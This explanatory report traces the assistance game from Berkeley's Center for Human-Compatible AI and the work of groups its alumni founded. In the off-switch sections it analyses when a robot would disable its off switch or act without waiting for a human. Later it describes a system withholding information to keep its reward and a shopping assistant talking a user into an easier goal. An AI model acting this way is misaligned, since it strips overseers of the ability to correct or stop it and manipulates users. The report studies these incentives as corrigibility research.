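# Research groups founded by former members of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and what became of the assistance game in their work

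## What an assistance game is, and the center that developed it

The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, with affiliated academics at several other universities. It opened in 2016 under Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Its best-known idea is the assistance game, a mathematical model in which an AI system helps a person without knowing their goal, which it must infer from their actions. Several CHAI researchers have since founded organizations and university laboratories, including FAR.AI, Encultured AI, the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT and a robotics laboratory at Princeton. Some of these groups still publish work on assistance games, while others work on problems that don't involve them.

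CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016) announced the center's opening on 29 August of that year. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* records a starting grant of $5,555,550 over five years. Open Philanthropy hoped that an academic center would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety, and that more of them would end up working on it. By that standard, people who left to start their own groups count as a success for the grant if they stayed in the field, whether or not they kept using the assistance game, the center's favorite model.

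CHAI's *About* gives the center's aim as developing the means "to reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems". The center worries that machines may come to surpass people across a wide range of tasks and find solutions that people cannot predict, some of which could do irreversible harm. Russell traces the problem to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a designer writes down a measure of performance and the system maximizes it. In *TI pioneer*, he told Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR, that this framework suited the research of the 1990s, when a program had to win a game or find a shortest route, but that it fails in the real world because nobody can fit everything that matters into one measure. In an example from his textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner is rewarded for each bit of dirt it cleans up, so its best strategy is to dump the dirt and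 clean it up again. Researchers call the gap between the objective written into a system and what its designers wanted reward misspecification. The assistance game is a proposal for building systems that do not need a finished objective.

### The game, step by step

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gave the first formal statement of the assistance game. It appeared in June 2016, two months before the center opened. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote it with Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, who all became investigators at CHAI.

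The game has two players. The human, H, is the principal, meaning the person or body on whose behalf the system acts. The robot, R, is the AI system, whether or not it has a body. In symbols the game is

G = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, r}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of states the world can be in. Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot, and T gives the probability of each next state once both have acted. Θ is the set of goals the human might have, and each goal θ determines one reward function. The reward r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) scores a state and a pair of actions for a human whose goal is θ. P₀ is the probability distribution over starting states and goals. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

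The game begins with a starting state s₀ and a goal θ drawn at random from P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both players know P₀. At each time step t, both players see the current state sₜ, choose their actions, see each other's choices, and receive the same reward. The world then moves to a new state and the process repeats. In the 2016 version, the players choose simultaneously. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) let the human move first within each step, so that the robot can learn from her latest action before it responds.

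A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The human's policy πᴴ can depend on θ and the robot's policy πᴿ cannot. Together they produce an expected return

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

where E averages over everything that chance decides, the goal included. There is one J for both players, so neither can gain at the other's expense. Nobody has to instruct the human to teach or the robot to learn, because each does so whenever it raises the return they share.

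The robot keeps track of the goal through a belief bₜ, which assigns a probability to every θ. After it sees the human act, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

bₜ₊₁(θ) ∝ πᴴ(aₜᴴ | sₜ, bₜ; θ) · bₜ(θ)

For each goal, the robot multiplies its previous probability for that goal by the probability that a human with that goal would have taken this action, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and this belief, so the robot can forget the rest of the history. Such a pair is the best the two could do if they agreed on their policies before the human learned her goal, but real people and robots make no such agreement. This matters because the update rule contains πᴴ, so a robot with the wrong picture of how people choose will draw the wrong conclusions from what they do.

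This original version is called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the assistance game with one fixed preference and a fully observed world, where the robot is unsure only about the human's goal. Exact solutions take a lot of computation even in this case, although the algorithm in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the amount by an exponential factor.

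### Why the human would teach

In the smallest example in the CIRL paper, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human moves first and can make two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot then acts once, on its own, and can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. It starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely.

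Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly better. Working only for herself, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that assumes she is working only for herself will infer from the two staples only that θ is below 0.5. The average of that range is 0.25, so the robot makes 90 staples, worth 45.90 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own move but gains her 4.10 on the robot's.

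The same comparison works for any θ below one half. If she makes two staples, the total is 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ), and if she makes one of each, the total is 51 of each, worth 51. The two values are equal when θ = 41/92. By symmetry, she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, which is the equilibrium Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report. A person acting for herself alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

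They also tested the idea in simulation. A robot watched a demonstration on a grid, inferred the reward with a standard algorithm, and then had to act by itself from a random starting point. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, demonstrations chosen to teach produced less error on all three measures than demonstrations chosen to collect the most reward. In their example, the reward-collecting demonstrator walks straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the map, while the teaching demonstrator visits both good areas. An algorithm played the human throughout, so the experiment shows that teaching helps when the robot learns in this way, but not whether people teach like this without being told to.

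### Four commitments

Someone who adopts the assistance game accepts four ideas: the system is uncertain about the objective; the human is a player who may act to inform the system; the system defers to the human because of that uncertainty, without a separate rule requiring it; and there is one principal. A researcher can quite easily accept some of these without the others, for example by keeping the uncertainty without the game, or by extending the game to more people.

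Uncertainty about the objective changes a system's behavior only when more evidence about the objective can still arrive and the system can do something to obtain it, or at least avoid blocking it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) recall the standard result that, in a decision problem, a system that can learn nothing more about its reward function may as well replace its range of guesses with their average and maximize that. It will then behave exactly like a system with a fixed objective.

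This is where the game differs from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. In RLHF, people judge a model's outputs, and developers fit a reward model to those judgments before training the system to score well against it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe the target as human approval of individual outputs, and object that approval is a poor proxy because it tends to neglect what an output leads to later. The CIRL paper contains a similar game, in which the robot learns during one phase and acts alone during the next. Its best policy in the second phase is to maximize reward under its average estimate, consistent with the general result. RLHF usually differs even more from the assistance game, since a fitted reward model is commonly a single estimate, with no range of guesses to average. Developers can collect new judgments and repeat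 the process, but during optimization the system has no reason to stop and ask.

The human's role as a player distinguishes the game from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the older method from which CIRL takes most of its name. An IRL algorithm observes someone's behavior, assumes that it is optimal or nearly so, and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two faults in this as a way to build helpful machines. The first is that a robot that watched people in the morning and adopted the reward function it inferred would try to get coffee for itself. This is easily fixed by making the human's reward the robot's objective from the start. The second fault is more serious. IRL treats the human as though the robot were not there, so it doesn't account for teaching. A person who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches teaches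 it less than she would by explaining the steps, pointing out where the spare supplies are, and letting the robot try, even if the first cups are bad. The word "cooperative" refers to this difference. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), a later paper on CIRL, explains that the human has an incentive to behave informatively so that the robot becomes more helpful.

The idea of a machine that helps with a hidden goal was already in a 2014 model of a digital assistant by Alan Fern and colleagues, which Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors treat as a special case of their own. Fern's group modeled the human as part of the environment, however, so the human in their model has no motive to teach the assistant the goal.

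The notation restricts the game to one principal, since there is a single θ and it belongs to a single H. The CIRL paper says only that an extension to groups with competing objectives would be interesting to consider. The off-switch paper allows that H could, at the extreme, represent the whole human race, but that reading gives humanity one utility function and so assumes that people don't disagree. The center's aims were broader than its first model. The research topics Open Philanthropy listed in 2016 already included tradeoffs among humans. In the interview summarized by ERR, Russell's remedy for chatbots that flatter their users is a system that is never fully sure of its goal and serves the interests of all humanity rather than those of one user.

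### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first formalized the remaining commitment, deference that follows from uncertainty, in the off-switch paper, which they posted in November 2016 and published in 2017. The paper concerns corrigibility, a system's readiness to let people correct it, redirect it or switch it off. Corrigibility is difficult to achieve because almost any fixed objective gives a system a reason to stay on. In Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off.

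The robot is considering an action but does not know U, the action's value to the human. It can act immediately, bypassing human oversight. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the robot off. For example, the action might be worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
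|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a human who is always right | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Wait for a human who errs with probability e | 10(1 − e) | −10e | 6 − 10e |

If the human judges correctly, waiting is worth 6 and acting is worth 2. The extra 4 comes from her preventing a loss of 10 that had a probability of 0.4. The robot waits because it is pursuing her good and can learn from her decision whether the action would serve it, so it needs no separate rule about obeying her or allowing itself to be switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human decides rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

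This result depends on the link between her decision and U. If she flipped a coin, waiting would be worth 1, half the value of acting, and the robot would do better to disable the switch. "The Off-Switch Game" uses the same point to distinguish its proposal from work by Nate Soares and colleagues, who in 2015 looked for ways to alter a utility function so that an agent would accept shutdown. The best they found was an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. The robot in the off-switch game has a reason to keep the switch working and no reason to press it itself.

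The last row of the table shows how human error reduces the value of waiting. If the human errs with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which beats acting only when e is below 0.4. Above 0.6, waiting is worse even than switching off. The threshold of 0.4 is also the probability that the action is bad, and the two match in this example whenever the robot thinks the action good with a probability p of at least one half. Waiting is then worth 10p − 10e and acting is worth 20p − 10, so waiting is better exactly when e is less than 1 − p. The human has to be wrong less often than the robot would be if it acted without her. A robot that is 95 percent sure will wait only for someone who errs less than one time in twenty. A robot that is completely sure will not wait for anyone who ever errs, a case that *The Off-Switch Game* proves separately. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*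 (2017), a later study of the same model, describes the requirement as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality.

Sometimes this is the right answer. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where nobody would want the passenger to have a big red button. But the argument depends on the robot's own estimates of p and e, which should concern a designer, because a robot that is wrongly confident or wrongly thinks its user incompetent reasons the same way.

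A constant error rate is a simplification. The paper assumes that the human lets the action proceed with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how erratic she is. At β = 0 she is always right, and as β grows her choices approach a coin flip. Because the stakes in the example are 10 in both directions, this formula also gives a single error rate, which stays below 0.4 as long as β is under about 24.7. With unequal stakes the two models differ, because under the formula errors become rarer as the stakes rise. That assumption is generous, since it fits slips over trivial choices much better than it fits a plan that is both important and hard to judge.

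For a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the authors derive the incentive to wait, Δ, as a difference of two terms:

Δ = σ² · E[dπᴴ/dU] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here πᴴ is the probability that the human allows the action, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the robot's uncertainty multiplied by how strongly πᴴ responds, on average, to the action's real value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch went off at random. If πᴴ does not rise with the action's real value on average, waiting is not worthwhile, however uncertain the robot is.

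In a variant where the robot receives a noisy reading of the human's preference, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but a designer who exaggerates its uncertainty to make it safer also makes it less useful. The exaggeration strengthens the robot's incentive to wait, and the loss of usefulness is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

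The model also covers a single decision, in which the robot can learn what the human wants only from whether she switches it off. The paper describes this as an important limitation. A robot with another way to learn her preferences might do best to disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and only then decide for itself whether to take the action or switch itself off.

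## Which groups count, and what it means to continue an agenda

Tracing what became of the assistance game after its developers left Berkeley requires a list of the groups they founded and a way to tell whether a piece of work still uses the game. Both involve some judgment. CHAI publishes a list of its alumni and their jobs, but many of them work in groups that someone else founded, and one of the most active founders has never fully left CHAI.

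### Who counts as a former CHAI researcher

A group counts if at least one of its founders held a research post at CHAI and now works mainly somewhere else. Doctoral students, postdocs and staff researchers qualify if CHAI or the person's own biography records the connection. A university laboratory dates from the start of its head's professorship, because the head can then begin to recruit students and choose what they work on.

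The rule leaves out interns, who typically join a project that a CHAI student or fellow is already running. It also leaves out groups founded by CHAI's serving faculty. Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the CIRL paper, founded the InterACT Lab at Berkeley, which develops algorithms for human-robot interaction. Its research is close to CHAI's, but Dragan didn't leave CHAI to start it, so it isn't evidence of what happens to the agenda when people leave. For the same reason, the rule excludes groups led by outside academics listed as affiliates in CHAI's *Our People*, such as Owain Evans's AI safety group in Berkeley.

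In this report, a "former" member is someone who is no longer at CHAI today, even if they founded their group before leaving. Requiring founders to have left first would exclude FAR.AI, one of the clearest cases of a CHAI student setting up an organization of his own. According to his CV, Gleave co-founded this research nonprofit in January 2022, when he was still Russell's doctoral student. The CV has his doctorate ending in 2022 and CHAI has it ending in 2023, but he cannot have finished before May 2022, because *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) counts him among the graduates of the twelve months starting that month.

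Karl Berzins, who co-founded FAR.AI with Gleave, is not known to have held a post at CHAI. FAR.AI still counts, because the rule requires only one founder from CHAI, but Berzins's role is a reason for caution about treating everything FAR.AI does as a development of CHAI's ideas. A little caution is enough, since Gleave describes setting the overall agenda for the research projects as part of his job.

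Andrew Critch is only loosely a former member of CHAI. He writes in his Foresight Institute profile that he worked there full-time from 2017 to 2021 and has since spent about one day a week there. CHAI still lists him among its current researchers. By spring 2022 he was working full-time as chief executive of Encultured AI, which he co-founded and which now trades as HealthcareAgents. This report includes him because his main job is at a company he helped to start, but a paper he has written since 2021 may belong to CHAI as much as to Encultured AI.

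Critch also founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that helps research groups with their operations. BERI employs Russell's executive assistant, who works at CHAI. Critch calls himself an organizer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and an adviser to it, but not its founder. He says he designed its system for distributing donations based on assessments by "grant recommenders". SFF meets the definition only if "founded" is read generously, but it is worth including because the design of that system affects which research gets money.

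Because this report requires a documented post, it treats two roboticists with very similar backgrounds differently. Andrea Bajcsy and Andreea Bobu both took doctorates at Berkeley, and in 2018 they wrote *Learning Under Misspecified Objective Spaces* with Dragan and Jaime Fernández Fisac, another CHAI student. Bajcsy now leads the Intent Lab at Carnegie Mellon University. Russell's 2023 report lists her as a recent CHAI graduate, which documents her connection, although the center's people page omits her. She received her doctorate in 2022, according to a profile of her by Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization.

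Bobu leads the CLEAR Lab at MIT, which develops robots and other agents that learn to do tasks for and around people. On her CV, she names Dragan as her adviser, but her only entry for CHAI itself is a talk at its 2023 workshop. Dragan has her own laboratory as well as her CHAI post, so studying under her does not by itself make someone a member of the center. This leaves Bobu off the list, although her research alone would group her with Bajcsy, and she co-wrote the paper on goal inference from dialog that came out of Hadfield-Menell's group.

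Rohin Shah is the opposite case. His doctoral work was on AI systems that learn to assist a user without knowing at first what the user wants, which is very close to CHAI's central idea. He then joined DeepMind as a research scientist. He started the *Alignment Newsletter* while at CHAI, but a newsletter is not a research group, so he isn't on the list either.

### The groups

The table lists the groups whose founder or head has a documented post at CHAI. A dash marks a detail missing from the biographies.

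| Founder or head | Role at CHAI | Group | Year | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Gleave, with Karl Berzins | Doctoral student from 2017 | FAR.AI | 2022 | Research nonprofit |
| Andrew Critch | Full-time researcher 2017–2021, part-time since | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | — | Nonprofit serving research groups |
| Andrew Critch, as organizer and adviser | As above | Survival and Flourishing Fund | — | Philanthropic fund |
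| Andrew Critch, as co-founder | As above | Encultured AI | By spring 2022 | Company |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Doctoral student 2013–2020 | Algorithmic Alignment Group, MIT | 2021 | University laboratory |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | Doctoral student 2013–2018 | Robotics laboratory, Princeton | 2020 | University laboratory |
| Andrea Bajcsy | Doctoral student until 2022 | Intent Lab, Carnegie Mellon | By May 2023 | University laboratory |
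| Karthika Mohan | Postdoc 2017–2021 | Oregon State University | 2021 | Professorship |
| Erdem Biyik | Postdoc 2022–2023 | University of Southern California | 2023 | Professorship |
| Dorsa Sadigh | Doctoral student 2012–2017 | Stanford University | — | Professorship |
| Dan Hendrycks, as director | Doctoral student 2018–2022 | Center for AI Safety | — | Nonprofit |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert, as chief executive | Doctoral student 2015–2021 | Hortus AI | — | — |

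The last two rows are provisional because CHAI lists Hendrycks as director and Gilbert as CEO, and a person can hold either title without having founded the organization. The Center for AI Safety (2026) describes itself as a nonprofit focused on reducing societal-scale risks from AI. CHAI records professorships for Mohan, Biyik and Sadigh but doesn't name a laboratory for any of them. CHAI announced Mohan's and Hadfield-Menell's moves together with three other departures, one to a master's course and two to companies, and none of those three involved a new group.

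Sources disagree about when Fisac started at Princeton. CHAI announced that he had begun in the summer of 2020 and that Hadfield-Menell would start at MIT in July 2021, but *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) gives July 2021 as Fisac's starting date. The announcement is better evidence because it refers to Fisac's start as past and Hadfield-Menell's as still to come, so whoever wrote it was unlikely to be confusing the two. The later report may have given Fisac Hadfield-Menell's date by mistake.

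For students, the second column gives the years of the whole doctorate, so a long entry does not mean a long exposure to the assistance game. CHAI opened in August 2016. Sadigh began her doctorate in 2012 and finished in 2017, so she belonged to the center for little more than a year at most. Shah's doctorate ran from 2014 to 2020, and he joined CHAI in his fourth year.

CHAI's alumni entries list no group founded in 2025 or 2026. This is only weak evidence that there are none, because the center updates some entries very late or not at all. Hadfield-Menell's entry still describes him as about to start at MIT in July 2021, though the same page lists a doctoral student who arrived in fall 2025.

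### Three grades of continuity

In his 2022 report, Russell calls the assistance game "one particular formal instantiation" of a broader model of AI. In that model, a machine's objective is to help people bring about the future they prefer. The machine is explicitly uncertain what that future is, and it treats human behavior as evidence, which it continues to receive while it runs. A researcher could accept all of this without ever writing down a game, so a yes-or-no test of whether a group continues the agenda is too crude, and this report uses three grades instead.

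A work makes formal use of the assistance game if it states and solves one, or an explicit extension of one. Stating the game means specifying its two players, their shared reward and the hidden goal. Solving it means deriving or computing what the system should do, at least approximately. A paper does not qualify if it describes the game in its introduction but then reports a system trained in an unrelated way. An extension changes part of the game and keeps the rest. CHAI lists several from its own students and interns, including one in which the AI system observes more of the world than the human does and one that uses social choice, the theory of how to combine many people's preferences.

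Work in the second grade studies the same problem, misspecified or uncertain human objectives, without using the assistance game. Most work on reward learning, including RLHF, falls into this grade. Work in the third grade studies a different problem, and neither its question nor its method depends on uncertainty about human objectives.

Fisac's doctoral paper *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* is a clear formal use of the assistance game. According to CHAI's summary, earlier solutions to the CIRL game assumed that the human and robot were both perfectly rational and could coordinate in advance. Fisac and his colleagues replaced those assumptions with models from cognitive science, in which the human acts to teach the robot and the robot treats her as a teacher who isn't perfectly rational. The paper changes how the players reason but keeps the hidden goal and the shared reward, so the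 problem is still an assistance game.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2021), which Gleave wrote with Michael Dennis, Shane Legg, Jan Leike and Russell, is a borderline case. It introduced EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions. Developers who have fitted a reward model to people's judgments could test it by training a system on it and watching what the system does, but any bad behavior might come from the training rather than the reward model. Comparing the reward functions directly avoids that confusion. The comparison is hard because two functions can differ in every number and still lead to the same behavior, as when one is exactly double the other.

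Such a comparison doesn't require a human player. One could measure the distance between two scoring rules for a video game with no uncertainty about what anybody wants, so on method alone the paper looks like a different problem. But Gleave describes the work as a new method for evaluating reward models, and developers need to evaluate a reward model mainly because it may fail to match what people want. The third grade requires both the question and the method to be independent of human objectives, and here only the method is, so the paper counts as a shared problem. Someone who cared more about techniques than motives could reasonably disagree.

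There is less room for argument over the research in which Gleave and others beat superhuman Go programs. Everyone knows that a Go program is supposed to win. The researchers asked whether an opponent could make it lose, which is a different problem from working out what it is supposed to do.

### Citations and mixed groups

Reading papers for their models takes longer than counting citations of the CIRL paper, but a count would include papers that don't use the assistance game and miss some that do. Authors may cite a famous paper as background, as an example of an approach they reject, or to support the general remark that objectives are hard to specify. A paper could also state and solve an assistance game under another name, and the 2014 model by Alan Fern and colleagues came too early to cite CIRL.

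Whether a paper continues work on the assistance game depends on the problem its authors stated and solved, not on whether someone could redescribe that problem as an assistance game. Russell reported in 2022 that CHAI researchers had shown formally that the framework covers many settings studied by other AI safety groups. If redescription were enough, groups with no connection to CHAI would count as continuing its work, and so would former members who had lost interest in the game.

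Each grade applies to a single work, so a group's work can receive several grades. Gleave's CV for 2024 includes STARC, a general framework for measuring differences between reward functions, and a study of how data poisoning, the corruption of the examples a model learns from, scales in large language models. STARC, like EPIC, counts as a shared problem, while the data poisoning study counts as a different problem. Since a single grade for all of Gleave's work would ignore one of these papers, it is more informative to ask which grades appear in a group's work and which of them apply to its main results.

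CHAI's own research is just as mixed. In the 2023 report, Russell lists assistance games first among the center's areas of publication, followed by recommender systems, adversarial robustness, cooperation among multiple agents, and social impacts. He presents the Go result, which he co-authored, as CHAI research. The year before, he wrote that interactions among independent AI systems, an "understudied category of risks", would be a significant part of the center's future agenda.

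So someone can leave the assistance game without leaving CHAI's agenda. Adversarial robustness at FAR.AI gets the lowest grade, yet Gleave was already publishing on it as Russell's student. A low grade for a group founded in 2022 is therefore not evidence that anyone changed direction after leaving. Showing that would also require the founder's earlier papers and, preferably, the work of people who stayed. Some of those people still study the game. Cassidy Laidlaw, a doctoral student at CHAI, for example, works on scalable methods for solving it.

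### Content and influence

The grades measure what is in a group's body of work, not what its founder would have done without CHAI. Hadfield-Menell, for example, began his doctorate three years before the center opened and was the first author of the CIRL paper, which also predates it. A formal use of the game at MIT therefore shows that he has continued with an idea he helped invent. CHAI may have provided the colleagues, money and time that kept him working on it, but the grade would be the same if it had provided none of them.

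Grading a group by the content of its papers can also understate CHAI's influence. A founder whose papers all address a different problem may still have gained a great deal from CHAI, perhaps an introduction to the field or a first group of collaborators. For example, two of the former students Gleave lists on his CV, Pedro Freire and Lev McKinney, were CHAI interns before they worked at FAR.AI.

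Some of CHAI's members were already interested in AI safety when they joined, and might well have ended up in the field anyway. Shah joined after becoming convinced that building safe AI was important, and Critch had been a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older organization that works on risks from advanced AI. Estimating the center's effect would require a comparison group, such as applicants with similar interests who narrowly missed a place.

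Restricting the list to founders introduces a further bias, because starting a group is unusual. Among CHAI's other alumni, Dennis and Alex Turner work at Google DeepMind, Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins at OpenAI, and Smitha Milli at Meta. If some of them use assistance games there, the idea is used more widely than the founders' publications suggest. However, founders may be more likely than other alumni to have kept working on assistance games, since they have more freedom than employees to pursue an idea that brings in no revenue.

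## Goals that change during a conversation: assistance games in Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT

In August 2025 Hadfield-Menell, who now heads the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT, and three co-authors posted a paper with a new version of the assistance game. In this version the human's goal can change while she talks to the system, and it doesn't have to be one the designers listed beforehand. The paper addresses a weakness that he and his co-authors had already noticed in his work at Berkeley: a system that infers goals can find only the ones it was built to consider.

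### Two ideas from Berkeley

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues asked what a robot should do when its designer has written a reward function that may be wrong. They proposed that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, much as inverse reinforcement learning treats behavior as evidence. In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to reach a target across dirt paths and lawns. She rewards it for getting there quickly and for staying off the grass. It doesn't occur to her that the robot might meet lava, so her reward function gives it no reason to avoid lava.

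The robot assumes that Alice chose a reward that works well in the setting she had in mind:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp( β · E[ w*ᵀφ(ξ) ] )

w̃ stands for the weights Alice wrote down, w* for the weights that match what she wants, and M̃ for the training environment. The vector φ(ξ) lists the features of a path ξ, such as the number of steps on grass. E is the average over the paths that a robot following w̃ would take in M̃, and β measures how good a designer the robot assumes Alice is. Bayes' rule turns this formula into a probability distribution over w*.

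M̃ contains no lava, so the lava count is zero on every path and the lava weight doesn't affect the calculation. Alice's choice is equally consistent with a reward that punishes lava heavily and one that ignores it. The robot therefore learns roughly how she feels about grass but nothing about how she feels about lava.

Uncertainty about the reward won't by itself keep the robot out of the lava. A robot that can learn nothing more may as well act on the average of its guesses, a known result repeated in the off-switch paper. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot plan for the worst case among reward functions sampled from its beliefs. In simulation, it reliably avoided the lava when each type of ground had its own sensor signal, and also in a harder version where it had no lava sensor and saw each square only as 50 numbers. Every method did worse when Alice defined her reward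 on the output of a classifier that could recognize only dirt, grass and targets.

The paper acknowledges two limits. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, so the paper predicts that follow-up questions to the designer will matter a great deal. The method also can't be expected to work unless the true reward, or something close to it, is among the rewards the robot considers. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), still needed a prior distribution over a space of possible true rewards. Both papers study a shared problem in the sense defined above. The first paper contains no game, since Alice makes only one move, before the robot starts work.

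Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, gave reasons to expect that designers will always leave something out of the objectives they give AI systems. Gillian Hadfield works in law and economics, where scholars have long studied how a principal can get a human agent to act in her interests. Ideally, a contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, but nobody can write such a contract. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

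Hadfield-Menell and his coauthor compared the reasons contracts are incomplete with the reasons reward functions are misspecified, and found that most of them match. People can't foresee every case, and working out the cases they can foresee takes a lot of work. Courts can't verify some contract terms, just as known learning methods can't implement some rewards. They concluded that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

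Some contracts are incomplete on purpose, because both sides expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield saw planned revision of the reward function as the counterpart in AI. They also saw a danger that a system expecting its designer to rewrite the reward might withhold information to keep the one it had. An AI system has no interests of its own at the start, but once it pursues a reward that differs from what its designer wants, the two are in conflict.

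### A goal that is not on the list

Under CIRL's update rule, a goal that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the human does, and a goal outside Θ has no probability to update. This causes no problem in the paperclip example, where every possible goal is a number between 0 and 1. But someone shopping for a cake may want it light, remember an allergy halfway through, and decide on the frosting only after hearing what the shop has.

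The group first addressed this problem in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024), in which a language model edits a list of possible goals during a conversation and tracks how plausible each one is. Rachel Ma, Qu, Bobu and Hadfield-Menell then formalized the problem as a game in *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, since retitled *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*. They drop CIRL's assumptions that the human has one fixed goal and that this goal belongs to a set known in advance. They draw on work in cognitive science according to which people construct many of their preferences as they go along.

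In the notation used earlier for CIRL, the changed game can be written as

⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ∞, r}, P₀, γ⟩, with θₜ ∈ Θ∞

Θ∞ is an unbounded set of goals in ordinary language, such as a light lemon cake without nuts. The fixed goal θ becomes θₜ, the human's goal at time t, and the reward at each step becomes r(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θₜ). No system can hold a separate probability for every goal in an unbounded set, so the agent keeps a short list of candidates and revises it as the conversation proceeds.

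When θ can change, the system may also be able to raise the shared return by talking the human into a goal that is easier to satisfy. For example, a shopping assistant that can't find any lemons could do well by persuading its user that she wants chocolate. CIRL avoids this because its θ is fixed, so the system can raise the return only by serving that goal.

The fellowship that funded Ma's and Hadfield-Menell's part of the work was for a project on this kind of problem. Schmidt Sciences' *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, a profile of him as a 2022 fellow, describes a project to "adapt the support of the reward distribution" as the system's ability to influence the world changes. The support is the set of goals to which the system gives some probability. The method that Ma and colleagues built adapts this set, but it doesn't take into account how much influence the agent has over the world or the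 user.

### From conversation to purchase

The method is called GOOD, for "GOals from Open-ended Dialogue". It works almost entirely by giving language models a series of different prompts. One of the test users is Zoe, a marketing manager who wants ingredients for a cake. According to her profile, she is allergic to nuts and likes light cakes that aren't too sweet, especially lemon drizzle. The conversation below is invented, but it uses GOOD's actual steps and thresholds.

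At the start, the list of candidates has one entry, a placeholder called Baseline that stands for any goal not yet written down. The agent has nothing to act on, so it asks Zoe what sort of cake she has in mind, and she says something light, with lemon. The language model then proposes several candidates, each a list of at most eight wishes or items. For example, one might list the ingredients for a lemon drizzle cake, another those for a lemon chiffon cake, and a third those for a lemon and almond cake.

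The agent asks another question, and Zoe mentions her allergy. A new round of proposals adds a drizzle cake with a tangy frosting. The model is then prompted to identify candidates that have become irrelevant, unreasonable or unsafe, and the almond cake is removed.

GOOD then ranks the candidates by having the model compare them in pairs. For each pair, the model reads the conversation and picks the candidate closer to what Zoe wants, or marks both as fitting equally well or equally badly. GOOD makes only 30 percent of the possible comparisons, so with ten candidates the model compares about 14 of the 45 pairs.

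GOOD turns the results into a score with a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a rate. For a candidate with w wins and l losses,

α = w + 1, β = l + 1, mean = α / (α + β)

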